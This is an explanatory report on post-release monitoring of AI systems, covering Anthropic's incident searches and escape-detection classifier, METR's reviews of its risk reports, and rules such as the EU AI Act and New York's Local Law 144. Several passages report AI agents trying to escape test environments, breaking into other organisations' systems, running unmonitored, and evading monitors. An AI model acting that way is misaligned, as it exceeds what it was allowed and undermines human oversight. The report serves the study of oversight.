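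In Anthropic's search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records, which would have taken about 200 people a year to read at two minutes each. A random sample of 3,000 from the full 481 million records would have had about one chance in 40,000 of including any of the four known incidents. Sampling works for common errors, but finding a serious fault this rare requires searching nearly all the records.

False alarms can bring back the shortage of reviewers. Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million daily conversations involve serious misuse, and a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. Human reviewers would then receive about 100,000 conversations a day, of which about one in 1,100 would be a real case. At two minutes each, the reviews would take over 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 full-time people. Real cases would also be rarer among the flagged conversations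 than cancers are in screening mammograms, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

A developer can reduce false alarms by adding a second automated stage, as Anthropic did, but that stage cannot recover cases the first one missed. If the reviewing model learned from similar data to the model it checks, the two may miss the same problems. Dutch police officers similarly tended to accept recommendations that matched their own intuition.

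Known test cases can show how much a monitor misses, as they can for human reviewers. In January 2026, METR published preliminary results from a prototype test of whether monitors can catch agents doing tasks on the side, and whether agents can evade the monitors. Developers would need to repeat such tests whenever the monitor or the monitored model changed.

Automated monitors can also shorten delays. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built a classifier designed to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For behaviour it can detect, this could cut the delay from months to seconds. Unfamiliar behaviour would still have to wait for a later review.

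Most monitoring tools check what a model writes or does. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could in principle help identify a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internal workings, and they apply this to monitoring after release as well. But developers would be unwise to rely mainly on such tools while researchers cannot fully explain how models work.

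### What outsiders can see

Outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose beyond what the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, scores developers' disclosure out of 100. Wan and colleagues reported in the 2025 edition that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

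Part of the fall may come from new questions and companies added to the index. The scores also measure disclosure rather than monitoring, so the public cannot tell whether a company with a low score does little monitoring or monitors its models closely without disclosing it.

Outside reviewers with private access can learn more. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR thought the evidence did not support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

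METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because, since the model's release, its own evaluations had suggested that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. The evaluations are reasonably strong evidence. The lack of public reports is weaker, for the same reason that a year without complaints is weak evidence that a benefits system works. Scrutiny after release supported the company's claim more than the evidence the company had originally presented.

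METR's next review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

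The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it was not a full inspection of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. If the risk is low mainly because of what the models cannot do, Anthropic will need better monitoring before the models become much more capable.

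### Models used only inside a company

A company can use a model for its own programming and research without releasing it. In July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff used its most capable model. Such a model has no customers to complain about it, and independent researchers can't test it at will, so nearly all the evidence about its behaviour stays inside the company.

Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, and it argues in its August report that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. The report describes automated reviews of records after the event and measures that block actions immediately. Reviewing records afterwards may be enough when staff can undo a mistake, such as a bad change to a program, but not when the harm is irreversible.

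Monitoring can only catch problems in the agents it covers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Similarly, the first search for hacking incidents missed the fourth one because it did not cover the records that contained it. A developer therefore needs a complete list of where its models are running, much as a government needs an inventory of its AI systems.

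Outsiders have begun to examine how AI companies use AI internally. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the assessment itself a pilot. An assessment that covers one month will soon be out of date unless METR or another outsider repeats it.

METR later examined more closely how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave it extensive private information but had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published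 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check it.

This access produced a disagreement that outsiders could not easily have reached on their own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August report had also revised Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The new threshold may be better, but the change makes it harder to track from one report to the next how close the models have come.

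## Rules meant to keep monitoring going

Anthropic let METR review its models but could have refused. Several governments now require some monitoring. Their rules differ mostly in who does the checking and what happens if nobody does.

### What the EU's AI Act requires after launch

The European Union's AI Act imposes heavy duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Dutch benefits office would have been both the provider and the deployer of its risk model.

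*Article 72*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Much of the data will come from deployers, but police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so a provider may know little about how officers use its forecasts.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Dutch parents were never told that a system helped make decisions about them. Deployers with reason to think the system poses a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short compared with the seven years between the Dutch model's launch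 and the data protection authority's report.

Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a copy of the provision, gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Reporting depends on someone recognising the incident, so an agency that counted every averaged debt as correct, as Robodebt's did, would have had nothing to report.

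Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

### Later dates and exempt systems

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up supervisory arrangements.

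The provider's duties to monitor and to report incidents are in a different chapter, whose date did not change. They have formally applied since August 2026. But the articles that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so these duties probably cover no systems until December 2027.

The Commission was also supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Lawmakers wanted to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisations, but authorities will find it harder to compare providers that measure different things. Guidance on incident reports was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) dates from that September.

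Systems already on the market get more time to comply or are exempt. If a city and a private employer each start using a high-risk system in November 2027, the city has until August 2030 to comply, but the employer's system is exempt indefinitely unless its design changes significantly. The employer's supplier can also keep selling the same model to new customers under the same exemption. A hiring tool could become steadily less accurate through drift without ever coming under the Act, because drift is not a design change. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to postpone a major upgrade or describe it as a minor one.

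### The Commission's powers over frontier models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers assess a model fully before release. Afterwards they monitor it and run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which can be dates, increases in computing power or wider user access. This suits frequently updated models better than a yearly audit, but each developer chooses and justifies its own trigger points.

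The experts who led the drafting expected these duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, to expand its safety unit to 100 people, or roughly 7 to 20 per company. They also warned that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The July amendments gave the AI Office powers over systems that companies build on their own models. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers, which is useful given how often officials misled investigators in the Robodebt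 and Dutch cases.

The first test came quickly, in October 2026, when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

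*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, although a spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If it does not, the Commission will have little power over models that a company tests or uses only internally, which are already the hardest for outsiders to see.

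### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a new report when they substantially modify a model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger.

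The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit, and the office's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders have had little official information to judge compliance by.

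New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Mayuga (2025), who then headed the city department that enforces the law, told the city council that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

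The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not set a ratio below which the employer must stop using the tool, so an employer can comply by publishing 0.75 every year without changing anything.

Few employers appear to publish anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others were probably breaking the law and some were probably exempt, but outsiders could not tell which. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the tool's output is the only or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other factors. An employer can claim an exemption by saying that its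 recruiters give more weight to something else, much as American federal agencies can by saying that AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. In a summary reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller also said that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

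AI Audits USA, a website about the law, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the gap is too large for the city's reviews to be good evidence of compliance.

The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits. Such promises can take years to carry out. The Comptroller made separate recommendations in 2023 about the city's own use of AI. By April 2026, the city had only partly implemented them and still relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026).

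### Annual reports and scheduled reviews

Several American cities require yearly reports on surveillance technology. Under San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, departments must get the elected Board of Supervisors to approve a policy for each technology, then report every year on how they used it, what it cost and what complaints they received. In Seattle, the city auditor and the inspector general for public safety also conduct yearly reviews. A yearly outside review could have caught Chicago's stale risk scores.

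The workload can overwhelm the reviewers. San Diego passed a similar ordinance in 2022, found it had hundreds of existing technologies to review, and extended the deadline the next year. An elected council that receives a hundred reports at once will probably read few of them closely.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before using a system to make or support decisions about people. Departments must then monitor the system's results and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. They do this work themselves, and a breach leads to internal government measures rather than a fine.

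In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 government uses of AI and automation. At the time, the government had published only 18 impact assessments, so the public could follow scheduled reviews for only a few systems. Many of the 300 tools did not make decisions about people and needed no assessment, so the difference between the two numbers does not show how often agencies broke the rules.

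Australia has promised more than it has enacted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms and a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body that could monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and committed the government to a comprehensive framework.

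The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on the framework a year later. One narrower change has become law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Such disclosure would have helped people understand their Robodebt debts, but the change does not require anyone to check whether a calculation is right or lawful.

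### Permission that expires

Under an expiry rule, permission to use a system ends on a set date unless someone renews it. People who want to keep the system must then argue for it again, whereas under most other rules its critics must argue for stopping it.

A French law of May 2023 allowed trials of software that scans camera footage for events such as crowd surges, fires and abandoned bags. The trials, held around the 2024 Olympics, could run until 31 March 2025, and the law required an independent evaluation. In January 2025 the evaluation committee reported that the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at detecting fires.

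The evidence arrived before the deadline, as intended, but seems to have had little influence. The Paris police chief had backed an extension in September 2024, four months before the committee reported, and parliament voted for one in spring 2025. The Constitutional Council struck it down that April because it did not belong in the bill lawmakers had attached it to. The government then included a new extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

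The permission therefore lapsed because of a procedural mistake, not because of the software's results. One case cannot show that renewal is usually a formality, but this one suggests that a deadline and an independent report are not enough. The law could also have stated in advance how many fires the software had to detect, and how many false alarms it could raise, for the trial to continue.

Local Law 144 is also an expiry rule, since permission to use a tool lapses when its audit is a year old. But an employer that lets its audit lapse is unlikely to be caught, so it might keep using the tool anyway.

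### How the designs compare

| Rule | Who checks, and who pays | What a version change triggers | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer, at their own cost | Full duties for an exempt system, if the change is significant | The deployer or the authorities |
| AI Act, frontier models | The developer, with the AI Office able to run its own evaluations | A new evaluation, if the developer's trigger points call for one | The Commission |
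| Senate Bill 53 | The developer | A new public report, if the change is substantial | Nobody, as the penalty is a fine |
| Local Law 144 | An auditor whom the employer hires and pays | Nothing until the next yearly audit | The city can fine an employer without a current audit |
| Canada's directive | The department | An updated assessment, if function or scope changes | The department |
| France's camera trial | A committee set up under the law | No separate trigger | Parliament, by not renewing |

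Most of these rules rely on the organisation that runs a system to check it or to pay someone else to check it. An auditor whom employers can replace next year has a reason to avoid difficult findings. The AI Office is less dependent on the companies it supervises. If a company builds a system on its own model and breaks the rules, the Office can recover its costs from that company, but that money will not pay for routine inspections that find nothing wrong.

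Access to data is also uneven. The AI Office can demand a company's records, whereas New York City's staff struggled to find violations by employers that published nothing. The rules are weakest on version changes, because nearly every trigger depends on whether a change is "significant" or "substantial", and the organisation making the change usually makes that judgement first. California's vehicle regulator dropped a similar trigger after companies objected that "material" was unclear. A rule could avoid this dispute by requiring a short standard test for every version.

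### The case against: cost and delay

Businesses object that monitoring rules cost too much, especially for small firms. Lawmakers accepted part of this argument in the 2026 amendments, which describe the Act's burden as heavier than expected. The objection is strongest for small systems, because the same number of checks costs more per case when there are fewer cases. The Act already lets providers keep monitoring in proportion to the risk, and a small supplier could start with fewer checks if an error would do little harm.

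Developers also worry about delay. If a full evaluation takes six weeks and a company updates its model every four, fully evaluating every version would take 78 weeks of testing a year. The company could instead run a two-day automated test on each of the 13 versions and a full evaluation twice a year, which would take about 16 weeks. The short test would miss some faults, so the company would also have to monitor each version after release.

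Stopping a system can also do harm. A hospital that switches off a sepsis model loses its correct alerts along with the false ones. This is a good argument for powers short of a shutdown, such as restoring the previous version or limiting the system to certain users. California can now restrict driverless fleets in this way.

### Whether the rules prevent harm

Most of the evidence so far, such as published audits, completed assessments and incident reports, shows that organisations did what a rule required, but the number of wrong decisions may not have changed. Incident counts are especially hard to interpret, because a rise from 10 to 40 reports in a year could mean that there were four times as many incidents, or that the number of incidents stayed at 100 and organisations reported more of them.

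To find out whether Local Law 144 reduces discrimination, researchers would need hiring results from before and after July 2023, for employers in the city and for similar ones elsewhere. They could also study the AI Act by comparing error rates over several years between hiring tools first sold just before 2 December 2027, which will be exempt, and those first sold just after. But suppliers may rush weaker products to market before the deadline, which would make the Act look more effective than it is. Researchers would also need error rates from the exempt suppliers, and the Act does not require those suppliers to collect them.
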